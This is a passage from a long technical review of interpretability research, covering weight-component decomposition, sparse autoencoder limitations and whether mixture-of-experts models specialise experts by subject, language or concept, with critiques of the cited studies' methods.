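This version found the five components of the pentagon network with lengths within 1 percent of the true ones. Bushnaq and colleagues then inserted an extra matrix that passes the two hidden dimensions on unchanged. The method found five components for the features and two for the extra matrix. Almost every input needed those two, which is the right result for a matrix that processes every input.

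The two versions give different results for the network with 100 functions. Both split the neurons' input weights into one component per function. The attribution-based version also split the output weights into 100 components, roughly one per function, while the stochastic version kept them as a single block that all the functions share. Bushnaq and colleagues think the earlier result was a mistake caused by a badly chosen number of active components. But their method also splits the block into roughly one part per function when the penalty on g is too high. In a toy network, the output error rises when this happens, which helps identify the bad setting. The same weights can therefore look fully shared or fully separate depending on one setting, and in a language model nobody knows the right answer in advance.

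### Weight components in language models

*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) adapted the stochastic method to GPT-2 small, using only two sentences about which sports Kobe Bryant and Tiger Woods play. Suppressing the directions of two components in the first MLP made "basketball" much less likely for Bryant, and suppressing another made "golf" much less likely for Woods. Each change mostly affected its own fact, as a researcher would want from splitting a shared layer, but a decomposition trained on two sentences can't show what else those directions do.

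In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) decomposed the attention and MLP weights of a small four-layer language model. These weights make up about 28 million of its 67 million parameters. Their version uses random ablations and also searches for the combination of removals that damages the output most. It found about 10,000 components in use, with an average of 205 needed per token.

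Many of the components in attention layers spanned several heads. In the weights that determine where heads attend, one pair of components was important on most tokens, the first on 97 percent and the second on nearly 100 percent. Removing the first greatly reduced attention to recent tokens. Ablating heads one at a time would miss this general mechanism, because the pair's contribution was spread across heads that also do other work.

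In some decompositions, a component still seemed to do one job when its input was strongly positive and an unrelated job when it was strongly negative. Two jobs that never occur on the same input can share a component, because keeping them together doesn't increase the number of components needed for any one input. The researchers therefore added a penalty on how often each component is needed, which favours splitting it. They aren't confident that this is the best measure of simplicity.

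The adversarial method may not work as well in larger models. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) applied it to one weight matrix of Gemma-2-2B and compared it with their own method, which ties each weight component to a feature in the activations. They gave a language model four text examples on which a component was active and one intruder, and asked it to pick the intruder. It picked correctly 20 percent of the time for components from the adversarial method, the rate expected from guessing, and 62 percent of the time for components from the new method. Components from the adversarial method were also active on many of the same tokens as each other, with an average Jaccard index of 0.44, compared with 0.03 for the new method.

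Cao and colleagues scaled their method to Qwen-3-8B and linked weight components from several attention heads into a circuit for indirect object identification. But their comparison with the adversarial method covers only one matrix in each model. They also dropped the adversarial method's losses on the weights and on ablating components in many combinations. Those losses keep a reused weight in one piece, so their method may be more likely to split it. Under their formulation, a transcoder is a special case of parameter decomposition, which suggests that transcoders and parameter decomposition differ less than they seem to.

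### The number of roles depends on the dictionary

No rule stops SAEs and transcoders from splitting a reused feature. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can store six features, one for each colour and shape, and uses two of them to represent a blue square. A larger one can store all nine combinations and use only one at a time, which lowers the sparsity penalty. In the small dictionary, a task about blue squares and a task about blue circles both use the "blue" feature, so the Jaccard index of their feature sets is 1/3. In the large dictionary, the two tasks share no features.

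"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" reports signs that some features are combinations of others, using sparse autoencoder (SAE) dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features for GPT-2 small. When a second SAE was trained on the feature directions of the first, a feature for "Einstein" broke down into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. Larger dictionaries also contain new information. Inserting some of their features into a smaller dictionary reduced the reconstruction error, so the smaller dictionary had missed them. Inserting others increased the error, because they repeated information that was already there. The number of roles a neuron appears to have can therefore be too low with a small dictionary and too high with a large one.

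Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, derives several of these distortions from the training objective. He shows that an optimal dictionary never contains a feature that is active only when another is. For example, it would not have both a "dog" feature that is active for all dogs and a "poodle" feature that is active only for poodles. It can instead use "poodle" alone for poodles and "dog" for all other dogs, which researchers call absorption. Ablating "dog" would then have no effect on a task about poodles, and a researcher would wrongly conclude that this task shares nothing with a task about other dogs. Dorrell also found that real SAEs satisfy these optimality conditions on their training data but fail them more often as the test data become less similar. This matters when comparing tasks, because their prompts may look nothing like the training text.

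Weight components seem not to split, at least in the small language model. Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of components available to their method from half to four times the original number, and it used 6,500 to 7,000 each time. In transcoders, the number of features in use grew almost in proportion to the size of the dictionary. A stable count removes one arbitrary choice from any measurement of overlap, though it doesn't prove that the components are the right ones.

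### What the parts leave out

Any count of a neuron's roles will leave out those missing from the reconstruction. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) created artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. Some features were far more common than others, as in real text. Four types of SAE each explained about 71 percent of the variation in the activations, but three recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true features, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43 percent. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common. If a neuron serves one common feature and ten rare ones, an SAE like these could make it look monosemantic.

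The sparsity rule made an even larger difference when all 3,200 features were equally common. TopK recovered 99.9 percent of them, while BatchTopK recovered 3. BatchTopK still explained about two thirds of the variation.

Korznikov and colleagues also compared normal SAEs on real language models with restricted ones, including one kind whose feature directions had to stay close to their random starting points. The restricted SAEs scored similarly to normal ones on how easily their features could be explained (0.87 compared with 0.90) and on targeted edits of the model's behaviour (0.73 compared with 0.72). A convincing label and a measurable effect are therefore weak evidence that the network itself uses a feature as a separate part.

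Splitting weights into components also reduces performance. When Bushnaq and colleagues ran their language model with only the components it supposedly needed, its prediction loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original had reached after 12 percent of its training. The corresponding figure they cite for replacing a single layer of GPT-4 with an SAE of 16 million features is 10 percent. The supposedly unneeded components also matter in combination. When an algorithm searched for the most harmful way to remove them, the output's divergence from the original grew from 0.8 after 20 search steps to 25 after 160. The researchers argue that complete robustness to such a search isn't necessarily desirable, but they don't know how much robustness is enough.

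Training a dictionary for every layer also takes a lot of computation, which is partly why *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) proposes treating whole experts as the units to interpret in mixture-of-experts models.

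## Do mixture-of-experts models use the same experts for every subject?

On exam questions, a mixture-of-experts model sends tokens from nearly every subject to the same few experts, but the questions resemble one another much more than their subjects do. On longer texts from different fields, many experts receive noticeably more tokens from one field than from the others. A few experts, sometimes only one in the whole model, matter for almost any input.

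Most of the evidence concerns which experts run, because the router's choices are easy to record. Fewer studies have removed experts to see what depends on them.

In an early test in 2024, Mixtral's developers counted how many of each expert's tokens came from each part of the Pile, a large collection of texts grouped by source. The shares hardly varied, and they concluded that routing follows syntax more closely than topic. *RouterInterp* divides a source's share of an expert's tokens by its share of the whole collection. If legal texts make up 10 percent of the collection and 15 percent of an expert's tokens, the result is 1.5. Most values were close to 1 or below it. However, sources only roughly correspond to subjects, so experts could still specialise in topics that appear in several sources.

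### Experts that always run

In *DeepSeekMoE*, Dai, Deng and colleagues (2024) wanted to make experts more specialised. They saw two problems in models with only 8 or 16 large experts. Each expert receives tokens about different things, so it has to store unrelated knowledge in the same weights. Tokens sent to different experts also often need the same knowledge, so several experts learn it separately, much as the small networks learned a second adder.

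Splitting each expert into smaller ones is meant to reduce the unrelated knowledge that a single expert holds. For example, a layer with 16 experts that runs 2 per token becomes a layer with 64 experts, each a quarter of the size, that runs 8. The number of weights and the amount of computation stay the same, but the number of possible expert combinations rises from 120 to about 4.4 billion.

To reduce knowledge duplicated across experts, one design runs some experts on every token and adds their outputs without a gate. These fixed experts are meant to hold what every token needs, so that the others can specialise instead of storing copies of it.

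A version with 2 billion parameters performed about as well as a conventional MoE model with 1.5 times the expert weights and computation. This result supports the design as a whole, but it doesn't show where the model stores common knowledge. If the fixed experts did all the common work, the router should pick different experts for different subjects.

### The same experts for nine subjects

In *The Illusion of Specialization* (January 2026), Wang, Xu and colleagues tested this on three models, including DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which has two fixed experts per layer. They grouped the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, into nine domains such as mathematics, law and biomedicine. For each question they recorded how much weight the router gave each expert, then averaged the weights over each domain. They compared the top experts of each pair of domains, leaving out the fixed experts and taking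 as many experts as the model runs per token.

| Model | Experts per layer | Active per token | Average Jaccard index | Lowest value | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 64 | 8 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.07 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 64 | 6 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.05 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 128 | 8 | 0.87 | 0.53 | 0.03 |

A Jaccard index of 0.87 means that two domains share about 93 percent of their top experts. DeepSeek-V2-Lite's router evidently still relied on the same experts for every domain, even though the model has fixed experts.

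The researchers call the most stable of these experts the Standing Committee. A member must be among the top experts in more than 80 percent of the domains (at least eight of the nine). From the experts that meet this threshold, the researchers keep those that best combine a high average rank with a steady one. In the layers they highlight, the committees have two to five members and receive between 30 and 70.5 percent of the routing weight. In about a quarter of all layers, the committee has only one expert.

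The 70.5 percent share belongs to a committee of four experts in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which runs six routed experts per token. Four experts that always run would receive 67 percent of the weight even if the router weighted all six equally. So the high share mostly follows from the same experts running every time, and is not separate evidence of concentration.

Common words such as "the" and "in" repeatedly activated committee members in several domains, as did "which", "what" and question marks. Technical terms went to many different experts. Wang, Xu and colleagues conclude that the committees handle reasoning and syntax while the other experts supply subject knowledge. The token lists fit the claim about syntax, but an expert's activation on question marks is weak evidence that it handles reasoning.

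### What exam questions have in common

By default, the researchers recorded routing only at the last token of each prompt. Multiple-choice prompts are short and usually end in the same words, such as "Answer:". At that point the model is about to write a letter, whatever the subject. The 0.87 may therefore mostly measure how similar the prompts' endings are.

A check that repeated the analysis for DeepSeek-V2-Lite on web text in ten languages again found small committees that carried 12 to 66 percent of the weight, but their members were mostly different. In the 14 layers where both analyses list committees, only 8 of the 32 experts on the exam committees are also on the web-text committees, and in six of those layers the two committees share no members. Chance would give about one shared member in total, so some experts do serve both kinds of text. Still, most committee members seem tied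 to the kind of text rather than needed for everything.

Committee membership also depends on how many experts the model runs per token. OLMoE normally runs 8. When it ran 6, only 39 percent of the original members remained on the committee, and when it ran 4, only 17 percent did. When it ran 12 or 16, fewer than 30 percent remained. Some of this instability may come from the selection rule, which can drop an expert because another ranks slightly higher and more steadily.

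Wang, Xu and colleagues also tested whether DeepSeek-V2-Lite depends on its committees. They suppressed the committee's routing weights in one layer at a time and rescaled the remaining weights. Accuracy on MMLU fell from 39 percent to 12 percent when they did this in layer 2, to 9 percent in layer 10 and to 3 percent in layer 26. Each time, the share of questions without an answer rose from 3 percent to more than a third.

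The researchers acknowledge that they didn't compare these results with masking random experts or other experts that run equally often. The results also look odd, because in layer 26 the masked model got only about 5 percent of the questions it still answered right, while guessing among four options would give 25 percent. Something other than subject knowledge must have failed, perhaps the ability to produce an answer in the expected form. Without the comparison, we can't tell whether masking the committee does more damage than masking other frequently used experts in the same way.

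### Super experts

The clearest ablation evidence concerns a much smaller group, the experts that produce extremely large outputs. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2025) found three among the 6,144 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B. Their maximum values were 744, 540 and 430, while the next highest expert reached 63.5. The paper also found two in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, ten among more than 15,000 in DeepSeek-R1, and one among 256 in Mixtral.

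The researchers removed these experts by skipping them whenever the router selected them. As controls, they removed the same number of random experts, either from anywhere in the model or from the same layers. The table gives the average score on nine tests of knowledge, common sense and school mathematics:

| Model | Super experts removed | Intact | Without super experts | Without random experts from the same layers |
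|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3 | 70.2 | 55.0 | 70.2 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 2 | 60.3 | 43.9 | 60.2 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 1 | 67.8 | 49.4 | 67.7 |

Removing the super experts hurt some tasks more than others. Qwen3's score on school mathematics problems fell from 89.6 to 42.4, but its score on an easy science test fell only from 79.5 to 76.1. The losses were much larger when models had to reason at length before answering. DeepSeek-R1's average on a set of difficult tests fell from 75.6 to 1.8, and it solved no problems from two years of a mathematics competition. On another mathematics test, models without their super experts repeated themselves until they reached the length limit.

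The router gives super experts exceptionally high scores for the first token of a text, and they write an enormous value to that token's residual stream. In Qwen3, this value grows in three steps, through one expert in each of three early layers. Attention heads in later layers then put much of their attention on the first token, which makes it an attention sink. A head's attention weights must add up to 1, so the sink probably absorbs attention when the other tokens aren't relevant to the head. When Su and colleagues removed Qwen3's super experts, the first token lost around 90 percent of the attention it received in most layers.

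The same experts had this role in web text, encyclopedia articles, Chinese exam questions, mathematics problems and computer code, both before and after the training that turns a base model into an assistant. They are therefore general-purpose units, like the few neurons whose removal made LLaVA-1.5-7b collapse, except that each unit is a whole expert. Superposition is a poor explanation, because each expert does the same thing to the first token whatever the subject.

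None of Qwen3's three super experts is on the Standing Committee of its layer. This makes sense if super experts act on the first token and the committees were measured at the last. An expert can be essential to every input and still receive little of the routing weight at the token where researchers record it.

A comparison with the super experts casts further doubt on the committee masking test. Removing both super experts from DeepSeek-V2-Lite lowered its MMLU score from 55 to 42 percent. In the committee study, masking the single-expert committee in layer 10 of the same model lowered the score from 39 to 9 percent. That one expert is unlikely to matter so much more than the two super experts, so the masking method may have caused part of the loss.

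### Why similar tokens get the same experts

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, give a simple reason why subjects might share experts. The router's scores are just a token's hidden state h (its residual stream) multiplied by a matrix P, so for two tokens i and j they can differ only as much as the hidden states allow:

$$\lVert P h_i - P h_j \rVert \;\le\; \lVert P \rVert \, \lVert h_i - h_j \rVert$$

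Here ‖P‖ is the largest factor by which the router can stretch the difference between two hidden states. If two hidden states are nearly the same, their scores are too, and the router will usually pick the same experts. The researchers prove a tighter bound that counts only the directions in which hidden states vary most, plus a small remainder.

Two very different hidden states can also get the same router scores, because they may differ only in directions that don't affect those scores. In measurements of five models, pairs of tokens with similar states always had similar scores, and pairs with different states sometimes did. Two subjects can therefore use the same experts even though the model represents them quite differently.

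Suppose every hidden state has two numbers, one that is 5 for all tokens and one that is 1 for law and −1 for chemistry. The router has two experts, A and B, and picks the one with the higher score:

| Router weights | Scores for law (5, 1) | Scores for chemistry (5, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| A (2, 1), B (1, −1) | A 11, B 4 | A 9, B 6 |
| A (1, 1), B (1, −1) | A 6, B 4 | A 4, B 6 |

With the weights in the upper row, every token goes to A, whatever its subject, because A's weight on the common number is larger than B's. With the weights in the lower row, the common number adds 5 to both scores and doesn't affect the choice, so law tokens go to A and chemistry tokens go to B.

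Load balancing pushes a router towards the lower row. Routers can fall into the habit of using a few experts and leaving the others untrained, so developers often add a penalty for uneven use. Dai and colleagues use

$$L_{\text{balance}} = \alpha \sum_i f_i P_i$$

where $f_i$ is the number of tokens expert i receives, divided by the number it would receive under equal use, $P_i$ is its average gate before selection, and α sets the strength of the penalty. With four experts and one active per token, equal use gives a sum of 1. If one expert receives every token with an average gate of 0.7, the sum is 4 × 0.7 = 2.8.

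Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick prove, for a simplified balancing penalty and small scores, that when a router is close to the penalty's minimum, the direction that all tokens share adds the same amount to every expert's score. This changes neither the softmax nor the ranking, so the shared direction has no effect on routing. In gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI trained with a balancing penalty, hidden states became more alike in deeper layers, but the router's outputs did not, and the router gave the shared direction little weight. In Trinity-Mini, whose developers balanced the experts without a penalty, the router showed no sign of suppressing that direction. The comparison suggests that the penalty causes the suppression, but it can't isolate the penalty's effect because the models also differ in other ways, including the optimiser.

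In this account, committees reflect information that the hidden states share, such as the syntax of the test questions. The researchers didn't test this on the committees themselves, but it fits the change in membership between exam questions and web text. It also suggests how committees can persist despite load balancing. The load-balancing penalty acts alongside the prediction loss, so it only partly suppresses shared directions. It also averages over all training text, most of which is not exam questions. A direction that all exam questions share still distinguishes them from other text, so the penalty puts little pressure on the router to ignore it. A model can therefore use its experts fairly evenly overall and still send every exam subject to the same ones.

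Wang, Xu and colleagues instead suggest that routers naturally centralise, and that balancing penalties may waste computation by working against this tendency. But they didn't train any models, so they have no direct evidence for it.

### Reading a prompt and writing an answer

Expert use can also change a great deal between reading a prompt and writing the answer. In gpt-oss-20b, a question from a difficult exam and an encyclopedia passage about Wimbledon activated nearly the same experts in the later layers. As the model answered the question, its expert use diverged from that of the passage.

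Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick used a single handwritten paragraph to find the 12 most-used of the 32 experts in each of gpt-oss-20b's last layers, then removed the other 20. Doing this in the last two layers raised the prediction loss by less than 10 percent on prompts from four different topics, but by much more when the text included the model's answers. Testing only on prompts would therefore make the removed experts seem almost unnecessary.

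The researchers suspect that the later layers already represent what the model is about to write. Since gpt-oss begins every answer with the same fixed words, its hidden states would converge by the end of any prompt. They converged less when the researchers removed the chat formatting, and a model without this kind of reasoning output didn't show as much convergence. If the researchers are right, the last token of a prompt is a particularly bad place to look for differences between subjects.

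Expert use also depends on who wrote the text. The researchers ran 60 models' solutions to 30 competition problems through three MoE models. For each solution, they listed the smallest set of experts that handled 80 percent of the routing. The sets for two different models' solutions to the same problem had a Jaccard index of about 0.6, no higher than the sets for one model's solutions to different problems. The sets overlapped more when the same model had solved the same problem twice. An author's writing style may therefore affect routing about as much as the problem does, at least within mathematics.

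### Experts that favour one subject

Some experts may still run more often for certain subjects. Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Gets Activated*, divide experts into three types. General experts run about equally often in every domain. Domain experts run more often in one domain, where the router also chooses them with more certainty. Driver experts have gates that strongly affect the output, which the researchers measured by slightly changing the router's scores. They compared sentiment analysis, MMLU and school mathematics in three models, and found that general experts accounted for most activations in all three domains.

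One method for finding domain experts multiplies how often an expert runs by a certainty factor. This factor is one minus an entropy term, −p log p, where p is the expert's gate. With natural logarithms the entropy term is never larger than 0.37, so the certainty factor lies between 0.63 and 1. The score therefore mostly measures how often an expert runs. A general expert that runs all the time would score highly in every domain, so telling it apart from a domain expert requires a comparison across domains.

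Hu and colleagues then multiplied the router's scores for the chosen experts by a factor such as 1.2 or 0.8. Raising the scores improved accuracy by about 2 percent on average for domain experts and 3 percent for driver experts, and lowering them reduced it. In Mixtral, accuracy on sentiment analysis fell from 51.4 percent to 44.1 percent when they weakened the domain experts, and to 43.1 percent when they weakened the driver experts.

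These experts evidently affect the answers, but the results give little evidence about whether subjects share them. The researchers didn't report how weakening the mathematics experts affects sentiment analysis, and they didn't include a control with random experts. Some of the mathematics results also look like an error, because strengthening domain experts and strengthening driver experts gave identical accuracies, to four decimal places, in all three models. The two types are apparently not the same experts, since weakening them gave different accuracies.

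In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) give better evidence that experts favour particular subjects. They sampled chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese text and code, and counted routing over whole documents instead of single tokens. For each domain, they selected the experts with a disproportionate share of the neurons that mattered only for that domain. On new documents, these experts received a larger share of the tokens from their own domain than from the others. The difference was 26 percentage points in Qwen3-30B-A3B and 13.5 in OLMoE, two of the models that, in the committee study, seemed to use the same experts for everything. It was smallest in Qwen1.5-MoE, at 3.7 points.

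The two studies are compatible. Most experts handle tokens from several domains, and the experts that run at the end of an exam question don't reliably indicate which experts run in the rest of a long document. Zhou and colleagues also found that format affects which neurons are important. Their lists of important neurons for multiple-choice and free-form texts on the same subject had only 35 percent of neurons in common, compared with 61 to 67 percent for two samples in the same format.

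### Hebrew, Japanese and English

Translated texts make it possible to change the language while keeping the subject the same. Bar Joseph, Arvatz and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs*, ran Hebrew and English versions of the same talks through two base models with 128 routed experts per layer, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Nano. They scored each expert with

$$\mathrm{LSI} = \frac{a_{\text{Hebrew}} - a_{\text{English}}}{a_{\text{Hebrew}} + a_{\text{English}}}$$

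where a is the average weight the router gives the expert in each language. They call an expert language-specific if the score is above 0.1 or below −0.1. That is a low bar, since an expert passes it with only 22 percent more weight in one language than in the other. Experts between the two limits count as common to both languages.

| Model | Hebrew-specific | English-specific | Common |
|---|---|---|---|
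| Qwen3, base | 28 | 44 | 56 |
| Qwen3, after more Hebrew and English training | 22 | 19 | 87 |
| Nemotron, base | 18 | 16 | 94 |
| Nemotron, after more Hebrew and English training | 0 | 1 | 127 |

Replacing Hebrew with Japanese gave a similar picture for the Qwen3 base model, with 25 Japanese-specific experts, 36 English-specific ones and 67 common ones.

The table probably understates how many experts prefer one language, because the researchers average scores across layers for experts with the same number. Expert 5 in layer 1 and expert 5 in layer 40 are different networks, so if one prefers Hebrew and the other English, the average is close to zero and both count as common.

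Bar Joseph and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing expert use in Hebrew and in English within each layer. The cosine similarity averaged 0.72 in the Qwen3 base model and 0.82 in Nemotron. In Qwen3, it was highest in the middle layers and lower in the early and late layers, the same pattern as the overlap between multilingual features in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In the final layers of both base models, Hebrew tokens went to a much narrower group of experts than English tokens did.

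After Nemotron was trained further on a mixture of 60 percent Hebrew and 40 percent English, its average similarity rose from 0.82 to 0.96, and the narrowing in its final layers largely disappeared. Its average score on six Hebrew tests rose from 65.6 to 68.0. The extra Hebrew text could have caused both changes, so these results don't show that sharing experts made the model better at Hebrew. An expert that both languages use heavily may also do different work for each, since its neurons may divide the two languages between them.

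## Does a single expert do one job or several unrelated ones?

A typical expert does several jobs, many of them largely unrelated. Its neurons are more specialised than the expert as a whole, so one expert can handle both medicine and computer code using partly different neurons for each. Three papers from 2026 support parts of this picture, though they seem to disagree. Herbst and colleagues describe experts as narrow specialists, *RouterInterp* describes them as collections of unrelated features, and Zhou and colleagues find that subject areas differ mainly in which neurons they use within experts.

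### How many neurons does a concept need?

Herbst and colleagues used k-sparse probing, which tests how few neurons are enough to recognise a concept. The method has three steps:

1. Collect 5,000 tokens, half of which have the concept, such as being part of a fraction in LaTeX (a language for typesetting mathematics).
2. Score each neuron j by the difference between its average activation $h_j$ on the two halves, $a_j = |\mathbb{E}[h_j \mid \text{concept}] - \mathbb{E}[h_j \mid \text{no concept}]|$, and keep the k neurons with the highest scores.
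3. Train a simple classifier on those k activations and test it on a quarter of the tokens, which it hasn't seen.

A concept is concentrated in a single neuron if the classifier needs only that neuron to detect it, and spread out if the classifier needs 32. The F1 score measures the classifier's success by combining the share of its "yes" answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds. A perfect score is 1.

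The study covered 58 concepts, including parts of speech, elements of computer code and simple properties such as capital letters, in six dense models and six MoE models. For each concept, the researchers probed every layer of the dense models and every expert of the MoE models, and reported the best result. The experts did better than the dense layers, and their lead was largest when the probe used a single neuron. OLMoE beat the dense OLMo-7B, which uses seven times as many weights per token. Mixtral, which runs a quarter of its experts on each token, did worse than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which runs about 6 percent. Herbst and colleagues conclude that sparser routing makes neurons more monosemantic.

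### The advantage of having more candidates

Reporting the best result almost certainly favours the MoE models because they have more candidates: 1,024 experts in OLMoE and 6,144 in Qwen3-30B-A3B, compared with 16 to 36 layers in the dense models. The experts' scores are also noisier, because the researchers tested each expert only on the tokens that the router sent to it. A Qwen3 expert receives one token in 16 on average, or about 312 of the 5,000 tokens, and only 78 of those are for testing.

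Suppose every layer and every expert had a true accuracy of 70 percent at classifying tokens. The best of 36 layers, each tested on 1,250 tokens, would score about 73 percent by luck. The best of 6,144 experts, each tested on 78 tokens, would score about 89 percent. Choosing the best one on one set of tokens and scoring it on another would remove this advantage, but Herbst and colleagues don't describe using separate sets.

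The same problem affects the comparison between MoE models, since those with sparser routing tend to have more experts. Mixtral has only 256. Even if no neuron looks clean by chance, the best of 6,144 experts is likely to contain a cleaner neuron than the best of 256, and we can infer little from this about a typical expert.

Unless the researchers rebalanced the tokens after routing, the router could also have raised an expert's score by sending it mostly tokens that have the concept. If 90 percent of the tokens that reach an expert have the concept, a classifier that always answers "yes" gets an F1 score of 0.95, compared with 0.67 on a balanced set. Luck alone is unlikely to produce the near-perfect scores that many experts reached, but luck and routing together might.

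Even a real success with one neuron doesn't prove that the neuron is monosemantic. A neuron that responds to both LaTeX fractions and French verbs would pass the test for fractions if few of the test tokens were French verbs. Finding one monosemantic neuron also doesn't show whether the other 767 neurons in a Qwen3 expert are monosemantic.

### Superposition in a toy mixture of experts

Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025) provide the theoretical support for this result in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*. They replaced the hidden layer of Elhage and colleagues' toy network with several small experts and a router. If only one expert runs at a time, each feature can interfere only with others in the same expert.

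They measured superposition by the number of features stored per dimension,

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{e} p_e\,\frac{\lVert W^e\rVert_F^2}{m}$$

where k is the number of active experts, m the number of dimensions in each, and $p_e$ measures how much the router uses expert e. The term $\lVert W^e\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the expert's squared weights, which equals the number of features it stores if every feature's direction has length 1. With one active expert, storing two features in two dimensions gives a score of 1, and storing four features as two opposite pairs gives 2.

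All the networks had 100 features and 20 hidden dimensions in total. The dense network stored the most features per dimension, and this number fell as the researchers divided the dimensions among 4, 10 and then 20 experts. The dense network also rebuilt its input more accurately at every level of feature sparsity, so its superposition was useful.

This is weaker evidence for the claim about routing sparsity than it seems. The three MoE networks ran 1 of 4, 2 of 10 and 5 of 20 experts, so the active fraction stayed between 20 and 25 percent as the number of experts rose. In another experiment, the researchers ran one expert at a time and increased the number of experts, which made routing sparser but also increased the network's total capacity.

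The measure may exaggerate the trend. Chaudhari and colleagues define $p_e$ both as the probability that an expert runs and as its average gate. The gates of the selected experts add up to 1. Under the second definition, dividing by k would therefore lower the scores of the networks with two and five active experts, even if they stored features as densely as networks with one. The comparison between the dense network and the four-expert network doesn't have this problem, because only one of the four experts runs at a time.

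Chaudhari and colleagues use "monosemantic" in a weaker sense than in the probing study, for features whose directions barely overlap, even if each neuron mixes several of them. In a further experiment with a standard random start, 461 of 1,000 experts had no monosemantic feature in this sense and 387 had exactly one, although each expert had ten dimensions. When the router's starting weights were set to assign features to experts, 335 experts had none.

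### Labels for whole experts

Herbst and colleagues also tried to describe what whole experts do. They ran 2 million tokens through each model in sequences of 32 and ranked the sequences by the size of the expert's largest contribution to the residual stream, $g_i(x)\lVert E_i(x)\rVert$. A language model read 20 of an expert's top 40 sequences and wrote a one-sentence label. A second language model used the label to distinguish ten other top sequences from ten sequences on which other experts were active. Most labels had an F1 score above 0.8.

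Many of the labels are very specific. One expert in OLMoE's last layer closes LaTeX brackets, one in an early layer completes chemical names ending in "-ine" or "-ase", and one in Qwen3 predicts the names of Iranian provinces, counties and districts. The researchers call such experts "fine-grained task experts". However, the 40 top-ranked sequences are less than 0.1 percent of the 62,500, so an expert could have one striking use that dominates the top of the ranking and many ordinary ones.

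In a further test, a language model wrote new sentences in which the labelled expert should help to predict a particular word, such as "room" in "the elephant in the room". In tests of 30 OLMoE experts, the labelled expert was usually among the eight that contributed most to that word. OLMoE runs only eight experts per token, so this mostly shows that the router selected the expert, which would happen 12.5 percent of the time by chance. The labels are therefore good at predicting some of the occasions when an expert runs. The control is less informative, because the expert stayed inactive on 80 percent of sentences written for other experts, while a randomly chosen expert would be inactive 87.5 percent of the time.

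The researchers also grouped the vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 clusters and measured how far the words that each expert promotes differ from the average for its layer. In late layers, the difference was much larger with 5,000 clusters than with 10. They take this as evidence that experts perform narrow tasks rather than cover broad domains. But merging clusters can never increase this kind of difference, so a finer grouping will nearly always give a higher value, even for an expert that covers a whole domain.

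*RouterInterp* tests the same labelling method on OLMoE and finds an average F1 score of only 0.31. Its test used 15 passages on which the expert ran and 85 on which it didn't, and this larger share of negative examples lowers the score by itself. A label that accepts 80 percent of the positive examples and 20 percent of the negative ones has an F1 score of 0.80 with ten examples of each kind, but 0.55 with 15 and 85. The scoring rules were also stricter. But the labels also seem to describe an expert's strongest uses and miss much of the rest. The positive examples now included ordinary uses as well as the strongest ones, and for 19 percent of the experts the label was so narrow that it scored zero.

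### Several small topics in one expert

*RouterInterp* offers an alternative account. Text contains far more fine-grained topics, such as diseases, anatomy or circuit diagrams, than a layer has experts, so each expert has to handle several. The paper predicts that these topics will be mostly unrelated, a view it calls superposed specialisation, and gives two reasons.

One reason an expert might do several unrelated jobs is that features interfere less when they rarely occur together, as in the toy models of superposition. An expert for diseases and anatomy would often have to process both at once, but an expert for diseases and circuit diagrams rarely would. However, related topics are more likely to need the same computation, which the model could reuse if one expert handled them.

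The other reason is load balancing. A single text is mostly about one subject, so a small training batch covers only a few subjects. The penalty for uneven use still pushes the router to spread the batch's tokens over all the experts, which splits each subject among many of them. This argument assumes small batches, but OLMoE's contained 4 million tokens, enough for about 4,000 documents of 1,000 tokens each. If the penalty covers the whole batch, the argument is weak for OLMoE, one of the two models the researchers tested. OpenAI hasn't reported the batch size for the other, gpt-oss-20b.

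To test their account, the researchers used sparse autoencoder features as stand-ins for small topics. For each expert, they estimated how much each feature raises the expert's router score relative to the score needed for selection, using the gradient approximation from attribution patching. They chose the 20 features whose effect was most specific to tokens that the router sent to that expert. A language model described each feature, and a clustering algorithm sorted the descriptions into about 50 groups by meaning.

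An expert's 20 features should fall into one group if the expert covers one coherent domain, and into about 16.6 groups if they are a random selection. They fell into an average of 10.8 groups in the last layer of OLMoE and 11.3 in a late layer of gpt-oss-20b. This puts experts a little more than a third of the way from random to fully coherent in OLMoE, and slightly less in gpt-oss-20b.

The figure of 16.6 groups for a random selection assumes that the groups are equally large. If five of the 50 groups held half of all features, a random selection would cover only about 13.4 groups, and the experts would look closer to random. Expecting a coherent domain to cover only one group is also too strict, because medicine might cover several, such as anatomy and drugs.

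The selection method also matters, because the researchers assigned each feature to at most one expert, the one it supports most. If two experts both handle medicine, this rule would divide the medical features between them and fill the rest of each list with weaker features, which could make both experts look more mixed than they are. The rule also hides sharing between experts. OLMoE sends each token to eight experts, so a feature usually influences the choice of several, but it can appear on only one expert's list.

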